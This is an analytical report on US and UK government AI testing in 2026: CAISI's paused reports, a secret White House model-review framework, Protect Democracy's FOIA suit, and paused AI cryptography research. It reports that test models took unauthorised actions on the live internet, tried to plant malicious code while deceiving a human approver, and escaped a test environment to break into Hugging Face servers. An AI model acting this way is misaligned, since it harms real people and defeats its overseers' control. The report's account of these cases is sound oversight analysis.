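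On June 9, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out the executive order of June 2. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to Gizmodo's summary of the Journal's story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI was to keep testing models and sharing the results inside the government.

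The reported reason was officials' growing worry that people could use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, to carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. The White House did not publicly confirm this. Its spokeswoman told the Journal that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

The worry is reasonable for reports that describe working methods of attack. But CAISI could have published the scores without the methods, or delayed a report until the developer had fixed the problem. Gizmodo also describes a rivalry within the administration, with some officials thinking the order gave a new group work CAISI was already doing. The pause may have had as much to do with who controls AI testing as with dangerous details.

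Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected on June 26 in a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office. Budd (2026) welcomed the NSA's expertise but asked the two officials to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". His arguments were mostly about competition with China. He wrote that open findings help other researchers and CAISI's reports on Chinese models help American businesses avoid unsafe products. He did not raise the possibility that the pause might spare American developers embarrassment.

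CAISI resumed publishing three weeks later, though the timing does not prove that the letter had any effect. On July 17 it released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. On July 23 CAISI and AISI released a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI. NIST later listed an item on Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, and guidance on handling incidents during training and testing.

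By November the government had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. On November 24 the centre asked for comments on draft guidance on measuring how much AI adds to what people can do without it, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of November 8, overstates the change at CAISI when it says the centre has stopped publishing its research. CAISI has resumed publishing guidance and results on Chinese models. However, none of these later publications assesses an American partner's model, and CAISI's findings on its partners' newest models remain private.

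### Chinese models and American partners

CAISI was already publishing more about Chinese models before the pause. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. CAISI later judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking only a modest improvement on an earlier DeepSeek model. In May 2026 it placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

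In late 2024, however, the American and British institutes published joint reports on their pre-deployment tests of two American models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Whittaker recounts in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* that Anthropic and OpenAI themselves described in 2025 how CAISI and AISI had tested their safeguards. The law and the agreements therefore did not rule out publication, at least when the developers were willing.

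Reports on Chinese models also include American models for comparison. CAISI (2026) found GLM-5.2 similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and similar in hacking ability to Anthropic's Opus 4.6. Both American models were months old by then. The Kimi K3 assessment by AISI and CAISI (2026) included newer American models but did not name them. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The best American models, with their safeguards switched off, reached step 28.5 on average. The two most capable models completed the attack in six and seven of ten attempts.

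These choices fit poorly with the reported security reason. Days before Moonshot was due to let anyone download Kimi K3, CAISI and AISI publicly reported that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. That finding is more useful to an attacker than the score of a model whose public version has its safeguards on. The best defence of publishing it is that attackers would soon have found out anyway and businesses needed the warning, but businesses that use American models could benefit from warnings too.

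The imbalance has simpler explanations. Chinese developers have no confidentiality agreement with CAISI, and it can usually test their models without asking because the weights are available for download. The AI Action Plan also directed CAISI to publish, "as appropriate", evaluations of Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party positions. The US government wants customers to choose American models, and unflattering results about Chinese ones serve that aim.

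Even CAISI's publications on Chinese models have become narrower. Khanna (2026), a letter from the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, cites reports that CAISI had dropped findings on propaganda and censorship from its latest evaluations. The AI Action Plan had asked for these findings, and they carry little risk of helping a hacker. Ro Khanna asked the commerce secretary to explain by September 1 why officials had blocked CAISI's reports and removed the documents about its agreements.

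### What Britain publishes

The British government has published several memoranda with AI companies on its website, including DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) and *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025). Anyone can read in them what the partners say they want from each other, which is not possible with NIST's summary. But the memoranda are broad statements of intent that also cover economic growth and public services, so it is hard to tell from them who may publish a bad test result.

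AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes a separate research memorandum in which the partners promise to share data and publish jointly. The planned work includes ways to monitor a model's written reasoning, and Google DeepMind (2025) adds research on models' social and emotional effects. Joint publication makes research public, but both partners normally have to approve the text. An independent test report is more valuable to the public when the developer would have preferred to withhold it.

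AISI's results also reach the public through the developers. According to Transformer, OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and its more widely available sister model, Fable, list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from CAISI. AISI, which has over three times CAISI's staff, may have found more. CAISI may also have found problems that the developers could not or did not want to mention. Ministers discuss results openly too. In 2026 Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, told reporters that AISI had shown that Mythos could exploit security weaknesses, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*.

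British law does not require this openness. The Freedom of Information Act 2000 lets anyone request records from DSIT, and so from AISI, but it has several exemptions that could cover test results:

- **Information given in confidence.** If a developer could successfully sue over the disclosure of something it supplied, the department can withhold it.
- **The intelligence agencies.** Officials can withhold anything that these agencies supplied or that relates to them. AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of the eavesdropping agency GCHQ, so this could cover much of their joint work.
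- **Commercial interests and national security.** Here officials must weigh the public interest in disclosure against the reasons for secrecy.

The British test for withholding commercial information is stricter than the American one in some respects. A British department that relies on the commercial exemption must usually show that harm is at least likely and then consider the public interest, whereas Exemption 4 itself has not required a showing of harm since *Argus Leader*. But the department can often avoid this test by relying on the exemption for information given in confidence. A requester could easily fail to obtain an unpublished AISI test report in either country.

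### The 19 unauthorised actions

On July 28, 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems and stopped the tests within about an hour. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), over the previous three days AISI had given seven models a hacking challenge in simulated networks, in 122 runs. In ten of the runs, models took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, a model tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive the person who had to approve it. That person refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

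AISI disclosed that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in the same run. The other nine runs with such actions must therefore have involved Mythos. That is about one in five of its 43 runs, compared with one of Sol's 35. These figures are a poor guide to how often the models would misbehave elsewhere. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents found and used material it had left behind, so the runs were not independent. AISI also could not tell how far the models understood that their targets were real.

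The report was embarrassing for AISI as well as for the developers. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It had no system designed to monitor the test as it ran, and it admitted it had been slow to reconsider the risks as models improved. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the model to treat the challenge as unsolvable within the rules. AISI promised tighter network controls and live monitoring, and planned a review by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

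AISI disclosed the problem quickly. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported the disclosure on August 4, a week after AISI discovered it. Before publishing, AISI told GitHub, where much of the activity took place, and other affected parties. It released a technical report alongside its summary.

The disclosure is strong evidence that a government tester can publicly criticise itself and its partners without immediately losing their cooperation, since AISI said it was still investigating with Anthropic and OpenAI. It is weaker evidence that AISI publishes every bad result. The story might have come out anyway, because some of the activity took place on a public website and at least one of the people involved had become suspicious. OpenAI and Anthropic had also reported incidents of their own by then. A failure confined to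 AISI's computers would be a better test of its openness, but outsiders would learn of it only if AISI published it.

### Law, institutional design and political choice

The legal differences between the two countries explain little about what CAISI and AISI publish. No American statute changed between CAISI's report on DeepSeek in May 2026 and the instruction to stop publishing in June. Britain's information law did not require AISI to report the 19 actions so quickly, or at all. The institutes' agreements with developers may matter more. CAISI published little about its partners even before the pause, which could be because its agreements have stricter confidentiality terms than AISI's, but the published descriptions do not show whether they do.

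The design of the two bodies is also similar in important ways, although their resources differ greatly.

| | CAISI | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Parent department | Commerce | Science, Innovation and Technology |
| Yearly funding | $10 million, or about $15 million with a government loan | Roughly $80–90 million |
| Power to make developers submit models | None | None |
| Agreements with developers | Summary in a press release | Text of broad memoranda |
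| Newest American models in its 2026 reports | Unnamed averages | Named in the incident report, unnamed in the joint report on Kimi K3 |

More money lets AISI test more models and write up more results, but it does not explain why CAISI stopped releasing some reports it had already written. Neither body is independent of its government. AISI's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and in September 2025 AISI appointed a former GCHQ official as interim director, according to Transformer.

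CAISI seems easier to push aside. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and the head of NIST took over temporarily. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been reporting informally to a White House office. Critics feared that officials might alter or tone down CAISI's findings to please the industry, while others thought the White House connection could bring CAISI more influence and money.

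CAISI's weak position limits its influence on decisions as well as what it publishes. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested an Anthropic model days before the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, but that its evaluations had little effect on the decision. Because CAISI did not publish the results, outsiders could not check whether they supported the controls. A bill in Congress, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write CAISI's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. The bill would make CAISI harder to abolish, but officials could silence it again unless it had a duty to publish.

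Political choice best explains the pause, because identifiable officials ordered it and could have chosen a narrower rule. It may also explain some of the contrast with Britain. AISI's findings embarrassed foreign companies, so the British government had less national prestige at stake than the American government would have had. But Britain also wants those companies' investment, and its ministers could tell AISI to stop publishing just as American officials told CAISI. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that on August 4, the day AISI's findings became public, the White House was meeting AI companies about a framework for reviewing their models, which it did not plan to publish.

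## The unpublished American framework for reviewing frontier models

The framework that White House officials discussed with AI companies on August 4, 2026 grew out of Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2. The order is public, but the government has refused to release the seven-page framework.

### What the executive order sets up

Section 3 of the order, which the White House published in full, gave federal agencies 60 days to complete two tasks. One was to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set a threshold. A model that reaches the threshold can become a "covered frontier model", the order's term for a model subject to review. The NSA director makes that decision after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and others.

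The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework that lets developers ask the government whether a model they are building meets the threshold. Developers can also give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before "trusted partners" receive it. They help officials choose these partners, which use the model to protect critical infrastructure before its public release, so the public may have to wait longer than 30 days. A draft of the order had allowed the government up to 90 days of access, but industry representatives argued that this would slow product releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*.

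The order protects the companies' secrets by making the government's access subject to requirements on confidentiality, intellectual property and nondisclosure. It also states that nothing in section 3 authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models. A closing clause says the order creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer could not rely on it in court to challenge a designation.

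The order classifies only the measuring process, not the framework, but it doesn't require officials to publish the framework. The order is also narrow as a safety measure because it bases designation on cyber capabilities alone. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify on that ground.

### The June restrictions on Anthropic's models

The government restricted two frontier models before either the measuring process or the framework was due. On June 12, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, sent Anthropic a directive about Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, and public access to both models stopped worldwide, according to the *Complaint* (2026) that the nonprofit Protect Democracy filed when it later sued to obtain the framework. The complaint also states that nobody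 had used this export-control authority to restrict access to an AI model before.

The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable, the publicly available version of Mythos. Anthropic probably shut everyone out because it could not sort its users by nationality in 90 minutes. It first restored Mythos to a limited set of trusted partners, which government agencies had chosen using unpublished criteria. On June 30 the bureau lifted all the controls, 18 days after imposing them.

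OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 without a formal order. On June 26 it released the model only to a small group of partners, and wrote that the government had requested this and that it had told officials who the partners were. Sam Altman called this "bad news". On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

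These restrictions may have been justified. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank that strongly criticises the administration's approach, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But outsiders had no published standard for judging either the restrictions or the decisions to lift them. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico, as quoted by PYMNTS, that the system for approving models was "almost vibes-based". He blamed officials who had dismissed the risks and so had not hired the experts they needed. Even secret written rules would be better, because the companies would at least know what to expect.

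### What the August framework is reported to contain

Officials finished the framework by their August 1 deadline. Two days later, an unnamed White House official declined to describe its contents to reporters. The official said that something being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to an Axios report that Protect Democracy's complaint cites.

On August 4, White House staff went over the framework with a group of invited companies. Nolan reports that the group included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, and that those attending agreed to the arrangement. Uninvited companies received no official information about its contents, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Most of what the public knows about the framework's terms comes from anonymous sources, many of whom spoke to Axios for *Inside Trump's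 AI framework* (2026).

| Subject | What the executive order establishes | What unnamed sources told reporters |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those that reach a classified threshold of cyber capability | Closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks, with neither term clearly defined |
| Open-weight models | No mention | Excluded, and the framework does not restrict them after release |
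| Timing | Up to 30 days of government access before trusted partners get the model | Developers should submit versions as close to public release as possible |
| Reviewers | The NSA director decides which models are covered | Officials from several offices carry out the review |
| Security during review | Rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider risk | High-security storage, detailed access logs and limits on employees' access |
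| Trusted partners | Developers and the government choose them together | No clear account of who qualifies |

The reported definition refers to national security risks in general, but the order refers only to cyber capabilities. Officials may have widened the scope to include risks such as biological weapons, or the sources may have summarised the text loosely.

The limit on employees' access is also unclear, because Axios did not specify whose employees it meant. Nolan takes it to mean the developer's own staff, in which case the framework would restrict a company's internal use of a model while the government reviews it. Internal use can be dangerous. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But if the limit applies to government employees, it is an ordinary precaution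 against leaks. If developers follow the advice to submit nearly finished models, testers would see something close to the public product, but the developer might already have been using earlier versions for months.

The framework reportedly excludes open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. This exclusion is hard to justify on risk grounds, because developers cannot withdraw a dangerous model once others have downloaded it. It makes more sense as a practical limit on a voluntary scheme. According to *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), a source told Axios that the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", and that China does not care about this. That does not explain the exclusion of American open-weight models, whose developers presumably do care. Nvidia, whose chief executive advocates open models, attended the August 4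 meetings, but its attendance is not evidence that it obtained the exclusion.

Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The British government did not answer Axios' questions about whether foreign governments could be trusted partners. If they cannot, Britain's AISI may have to wait longer to test the newest American models.

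### Protect Democracy's lawsuit

On August 7 Protect Democracy sent FOIA requests to the White House cyber and science offices, the Treasury Department and the Bureau of Industry and Security. It asked for the framework's text, the participants' names, the terms of participation and the programme's legal authority. It did not ask for the classified tests or thresholds. It also asked about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse created under the same executive order to help the government and industry find and fix software flaws. The White House had launched GOLD EAGLE in July with a short press release that named no participating company.

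After the cyber office said it would need more than the usual 20 days, Protect Democracy sued on September 1 and asked for a faster response. It argued that developers release new models every few weeks or months, so the records could be out of date before an ordinary FOIA case ended.

The government answered quickly, but disclosed little about the framework. By September 15 it had produced 132 pages. The AI researcher Gary Marcus received copies, and wrote that the framework had come to light only "very partly" (Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). On the same day, the two sides filed a joint report with the court in which Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories of records:

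- the framework's text
- the terms of participation in GOLD EAGLE that the government had given to AI companies
- documents identifying the trusted partners
- records of the legal authority for both programmes

On October 30 the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found in these categories, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government did so despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. The refusal may not have broken that agreement, since agencies in FOIA cases often promise only to search for records and explain what they withhold.

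The government's letter came with a Vaughn index, a list that describes each withheld record and gives the legal grounds for withholding it.

| Withheld records | Pages | FOIA exemptions cited |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31 | 7 | 1 (classified), 3 (protected by another statute) and 5 (internal advice) |
| Draft executive order on AI security, dated May 24 | 7 | 5 |
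| 28 emails and letters telling AI developers which trusted partners could have a covered model early, June 25 to September 17 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 (business information) |

### How strong the government's grounds are

The government's claim that the framework is classified is hard to reconcile with the White House official's remark in August implying it was not. The official may have been mistaken, only part of the text may be secret, or officials may have classified the framework only after Protect Democracy asked for it, which the rules sometimes allow. The letter's warning of "grave damage" to national security matches none of the three levels in the classification order; the nearest are "serious" and "exceptionally grave". This may be careless drafting, but a judge could reasonably ask which level officials chose, and when.

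For Exemption 3, the government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which encourages companies to tell the government about cyber threats by protecting what they share. Rules that officials wrote themselves do not obviously qualify for that protection, although parts of them could reveal what companies had shared.

FOIA's Exemption 5 protects advice that officials exchange before making a decision, as well as lawyers' advice and the president's confidential communications. Courts generally give less protection to rules that an agency has adopted, and the government has already shown this framework to outside companies. The government may have a stronger claim under the presidential communications privilege, which can also cover final documents.

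The government also said that it could not release any part of the records separately. This is its least convincing claim about the framework, because the executive order already describes what the framework has to do, so at least some of the framework's sentences probably repeat the order.

The government cites the companies' confidentiality only for the 28 records about trusted partners. It says these partners come from confidential customer lists that the developers gave to the cyber office. A developer has a legitimate reason to hide its customers from competitors, and hackers might attack a business known to have an unreleased model. But the records also show which customers the government cleared for early access. If the companies' confidentiality keeps those decisions secret, this is mutual shielding. The confidentiality claim may make little difference, because the government also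 claims that the same records are classified, so they could stay secret even if every developer agreed to publish its list.

The only document the government identified on the programmes' legal authority is the draft executive order, which includes a discussion between the cyber office and Justice Department lawyers. The draft is from May 24, before Trump signed the final order and two months before officials finished the framework. The government may think it needs no special authority to accept models that companies offer voluntarily, but it could say so without revealing any lawyer's advice. The index also lists no terms of participation for GOLD EAGLE. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's grounds by November 6.

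### The objections to secret rules

In September more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework (Gold 2026, in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). Protect Democracy objects that officials have shown the rules to a few AI companies but not to the public. It also argues that Congress cannot properly oversee a programme whose terms it has not seen, and that courts cannot review actions they cannot identify.

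By late August, about six weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had published a detailed account, as had METR and Redwood Research, two independent groups it had invited to investigate. Protect Democracy points out that researchers now working to prevent similar attacks cannot tell whether the government's review checks for them. They may therefore duplicate the government's tests or leave a gap that each side assumes the other has filled.

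Smaller developers told Nolan they worry that customers might come to prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. Developers of open-weight models were unsure whether they could submit a model at all. The exclusion might also help them, since they would not have to wait for a review while trying to catch up with the leading companies. It is too early to tell which effect is larger. A small developer of a closed model can ask the government whether its model qualifies, but it has to reveal something about the model to find out.

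Critics on the left and right also argue that the voluntary scheme works as a licence. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) made this argument on June 26, after the restrictions on Fable and GPT-5.6. The Center for American Progress agrees and describes the export controls on Anthropic as an implicit threat to every developer.

A simple calculation shows how a voluntary review can become hard to refuse. Let *c* be what a company loses by delaying a model for review, *p* the extra chance that the government will restrict the model if the company skips the review, and *L* the loss from that restriction. A company that cares only about its expected losses will submit the model if

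*c* < *pL*.

Suppose a review costs the company $30 million and a restriction would cost it $300 million (both figures are invented). The company should submit if skipping the review raises the chance of a restriction by more than ten percentage points. After the June restrictions, no developer could assume that the chance was close to zero. Secrecy adds to the pressure, because a company that does not know when the government would act may submit a model to be safe. The companies that attended the August meeting may know more than their smaller rivals about when it would act, but the June restrictions came before there was a framework to consult.

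The calculation leaves out the benefits of a review, which could reveal dangerous flaws before release or reassure customers, so a company might submit its models gladly. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company is cooperating willingly or out of fear unless they know what happens to a company that refuses.

Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully require permits without authority from Congress, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. That protects a company willing to sue. But if a company agrees to an informal request, as OpenAI did, a judge may have no order to review. The telephone companies' informal arrangements with intelligence agencies after 2001 similarly avoided judges.

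### Could the rules be public while the tests stay secret?

There is a good case for classifying the tests and the exact threshold. If the NSA published them, foreign governments could learn which kinds of attack it considers dangerous and how well it can measure them. A developer could also train a model to score just below the threshold without making it much safer.

Officials could also argue that their methods are too new for published rules. In November, CAISI was still asking for comments on how to measure what AI adds to people's abilities, and the advice to companies about which version of a model to submit had reportedly taken shape only in July. A public rule could soon be outdated, and officials might hesitate to change it for fear of seeming inconsistent. This is a reason to date the rules and revise them often, but a weak reason to hide them. Companies have to follow the same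 changing rules, and officials were willing to show the companies a version in August.

The United States already publishes the rules for some secret decisions. In 2017 the White House released the charter of the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which officials use to decide whether to tell a manufacturer about a software flaw or keep it for spying. The charter names the agencies involved and the factors they consider, but decisions about particular flaws usually stay secret. The process and the 2026 framework cover similar subjects, and the NSA has a central role in both.

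The government could publish the AI framework in much the same way. It could state which offices review a model, how long they have, whether the developer's staff may use the model in the meantime, and what happens if the developer refuses or the model does badly. It could also cite its legal authority and list the criteria for choosing trusted partners. None of this would help someone carry out a cyberattack. Test questions, working attack methods and unfixed weaknesses would remain classified.

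The threshold is harder to deal with. A description in words, such as the ability to break into a well-defended network without human help, would tell small developers roughly where they stand, but would still give adversaries some idea of the NSA's priorities. Officials could publish the description and show the exact figures to congressional committees. They could redact any sentence in the framework that reveals a figure and release the rest.

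Even if the rules were published, outsiders would need at least a yearly count of the models reviewed, delayed and restricted, with general reasons, to tell whether officials were following them. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wants to move oversight of frontier models to a civilian agency, where she thinks people could question it more easily. But a civilian agency would not guarantee openness, as the halt to CAISI's reports in June showed.

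### Models that the NSA reportedly held back

The NSA may be doing more than the published order suggests. In August its deputy director said it wanted access to "all" AI models, but did not name the companies in the testing programme (DiMolfetta 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). VandeHei (2026) reported on December 6, in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down. He wrote that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models" and compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime.

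The report is important but hard to assess, because VandeHei did not name the models or identify a source for the claim. "Several" could include Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6, whose restrictions were already public. It could also mean that officials stopped other models unknown to the public. VandeHei also did not explain how officials stopped the models. The executive order lets the NSA director designate a model for review, but gives nobody the power to reject one. Officials could have used export controls again or asked the developers to hold the models back.

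VandeHei called the government's involvement "smart, proactive thinking" and argued that no other federal agency has the skills and staff to test the best models for dangerous abilities. His article also reports that the NSA's concern about AI research on encryption led the administration to ask developers to pause some of that work. If a model could do serious damage, a quiet delay might well be the safest course, since an announcement could prompt thieves to look for it.

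Secrecy would still prevent outsiders from telling a justified delay from a mistaken one, or from a favour to a competitor. The affected developer might not complain, because news of a rejected model could worry its customers and investors. By September two leading AI companies were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public. Securities law may eventually require such companies to disclose a delay that matters to investors, even if the government never publishes its reasons.

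## The paused cryptography research

Secrecy is easiest to defend when an AI company discovers a way to attack systems that nobody can repair quickly. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, according to a joint statement on Anthropic's website (2026). They told the US government, which warned the public in December without saying which kinds of encryption were weak.

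### Why a mathematical weakness is hard to repair

Encryption protects bank logins, calls, chats and Wi-Fi networks, and helps keep hackers out of cars and electrical grids, according to *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026). Much of this encryption depends on public-key cryptography, which lets two computers agree on a secret key over an open network and lets a phone check that an update really came from its maker. Public-key cryptography uses calculations that are easy to do but, as far as anyone knows, impractical to reverse. RSA, one of the two main families, relies on the difficulty of working out which two prime numbers someone multiplied to get a very large number. The other, elliptic-curve cryptography, relies on a different problem.

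A software maker can fix an ordinary bug by correcting the code and sending out an update. When the mathematics behind an encryption method is weak, correct code does not help, and the only real repair is to switch to another method. Both ends of every connection have to support the new method, and owners cannot update some devices at all. Switching also does not protect messages that a spy has already copied. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces a press release in which the NSA warned that adversaries are storing encrypted data now to read later.

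A cryptographic weakness can be real but not yet practical to exploit. P-256, a common elliptic curve, is supposed to offer 128 bits of security, meaning the best known attack takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. If an attacker could perform 10¹⁸ steps a second (an invented figure), that attack would take about 11 trillion years. A new method that needed only 2¹⁰⁰ steps would take 40,000 years, and one that needed 2⁸⁰ would take two weeks. Cryptographers might call the curve "broken" in either case, because both methods are faster than the attack its designers planned for, but only the second would be fast enough to let anyone read a message.

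### From private reports to public statements

The secret lasted for months before it began to come out in late November:

- **Summer.** Private talks began between the Trump administration and the leading developers. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption, VandeHei reported.
- **October.** Anthropic put its AI-powered cryptography research on hold, according to an anonymous source in a Reuters story, The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*.
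- **November.** Google's cryptography research came to a near standstill. On November 30, The Information reported that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems that might break cryptography, according to the technology blog int08h (2026), in *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked*.
- **December 2.** The NSA, the White House cyber office and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in use. The NSA urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses methods designed to resist future quantum computers.
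- **December 3.** The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency, according to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*.
- **December 5.** Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in their joint statement that they had found the weaknesses.
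- **December 6.** Reuters reported that Google had paused its research too, and that the NSA was considering wider restrictions.

### The pauses the companies did not announce

According to Reuters' sources, the two companies had already paused cryptography research at the NSA's request when they issued their joint statement of December 5. The statement does not announce or hint at a pause. In it, the companies wrote that they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release, and they cited the view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

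The two accounts may be compatible, because the companies could have continued routine tests of new models while stopping the search for new attacks. VandeHei could not establish whether every company had complied with the request. When Reuters asked, OpenAI pointed to the joint statement, and Anthropic, Google and the NSA did not respond. The evidence for the pauses is fairly strong, because several news organisations reported them within a week, but it comes from anonymous sources.

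The companies also wrote that they had consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when". In practice this could amount to a joint veto over disclosure. Keeping the attack methods secret is easy to justify, but keeping a pause secret is harder to justify, because knowing about it would do little to help an attacker once the government had announced that the weaknesses existed.

### What came out and what stayed secret

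| Subject | What the companies disclosed | What they withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Two companies found weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models | Which models found them, and how many weaknesses there are |
| Affected algorithms | The weaknesses do not affect the new post-quantum standards | The names of the weak algorithms |
| Methods | The weaknesses are in the mathematics and have always existed | How the attacks work |
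| Danger | There is no immediate threat to the public | How much computing power an attack would need |
| Dates | They made the discoveries "in recent months" and reported them promptly | The exact dates |
| Precautions | They restricted access to the findings and tightened security | Whether they paused research |

Within hours, outsiders began trying to infer what had not been disclosed. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, compared the NSA's new guidance with its older recommendations and concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought, and that RSA might still serve as a stopgap. His inference is plausible but far from certain. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the guidance told operators to remove several methods without describing them as broken, and that none of those methods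 had been approved for national security systems anyway.

Other clues differed slightly. Matthew Prince, whose company Cloudflare carries much of the internet's traffic, wrote that he had received a briefing and that people should assume the problem affected both RSA and elliptic curves. The security writer Bruce Schneier said a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken, though not necessarily in the everyday sense. Cook (2026) observed in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific* that by December 5 the rumours had gone from vague to specific. Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts said there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption.

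Partial disclosure also caused problems. Bitcoin, which uses elliptic curves to prove who owns which coins, fell by as much as 14% on December 3, according to *‘This isn’t over’* (Nolan, 2026). Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, worries that panic will push organisations into a rushed upgrade. Soghoian (2026) argues in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that this would cost more than a planned upgrade and could knock important systems offline. A fuller announcement might have frightened people just as much, but they would have known which systems to repair first.

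### Does the case meet the conditions for coordinated disclosure?

In coordinated disclosure, the finder of a flaw normally publishes it when the fix is ready or a deadline passes. Software researchers often allow 90 days. The deadline gives a slow manufacturer a reason to act and stops a temporary secret from becoming permanent. This kind of secrecy is justified if a fix exists, the people at risk get a warning, and the parties set an end date.

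A fix exists in the main post-quantum standards that NIST, the US standards agency, published in 2024. NIST (2026) said on December 3 that it remained confident in them, but installing them is slow. Federal agencies have until 2030 or 2031 to convert their most important systems, depending on the function. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that Google had set itself a target of 2029. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had previously planned.

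A rule of thumb from the cryptographer Michele Mosca shows what secrecy can achieve in the meantime. Let *x* be the number of years that data must stay confidential, *y* the years needed to install new encryption, and *z* the years until an attacker can break the old kind. Data are in danger if

*x* + *y* > *z*.

A clinic that needs three years to upgrade and must protect its records for ten is safe only if no attacker succeeds for 13 years. A company that signs software updates needs to prevent forgeries only until it has upgraded. Keeping an attack method secret increases *z*, the time until an attacker succeeds. If the company also needs three years to upgrade, three years of secrecy could protect its updates, but it would not protect clinic records that a spy copied in transit.

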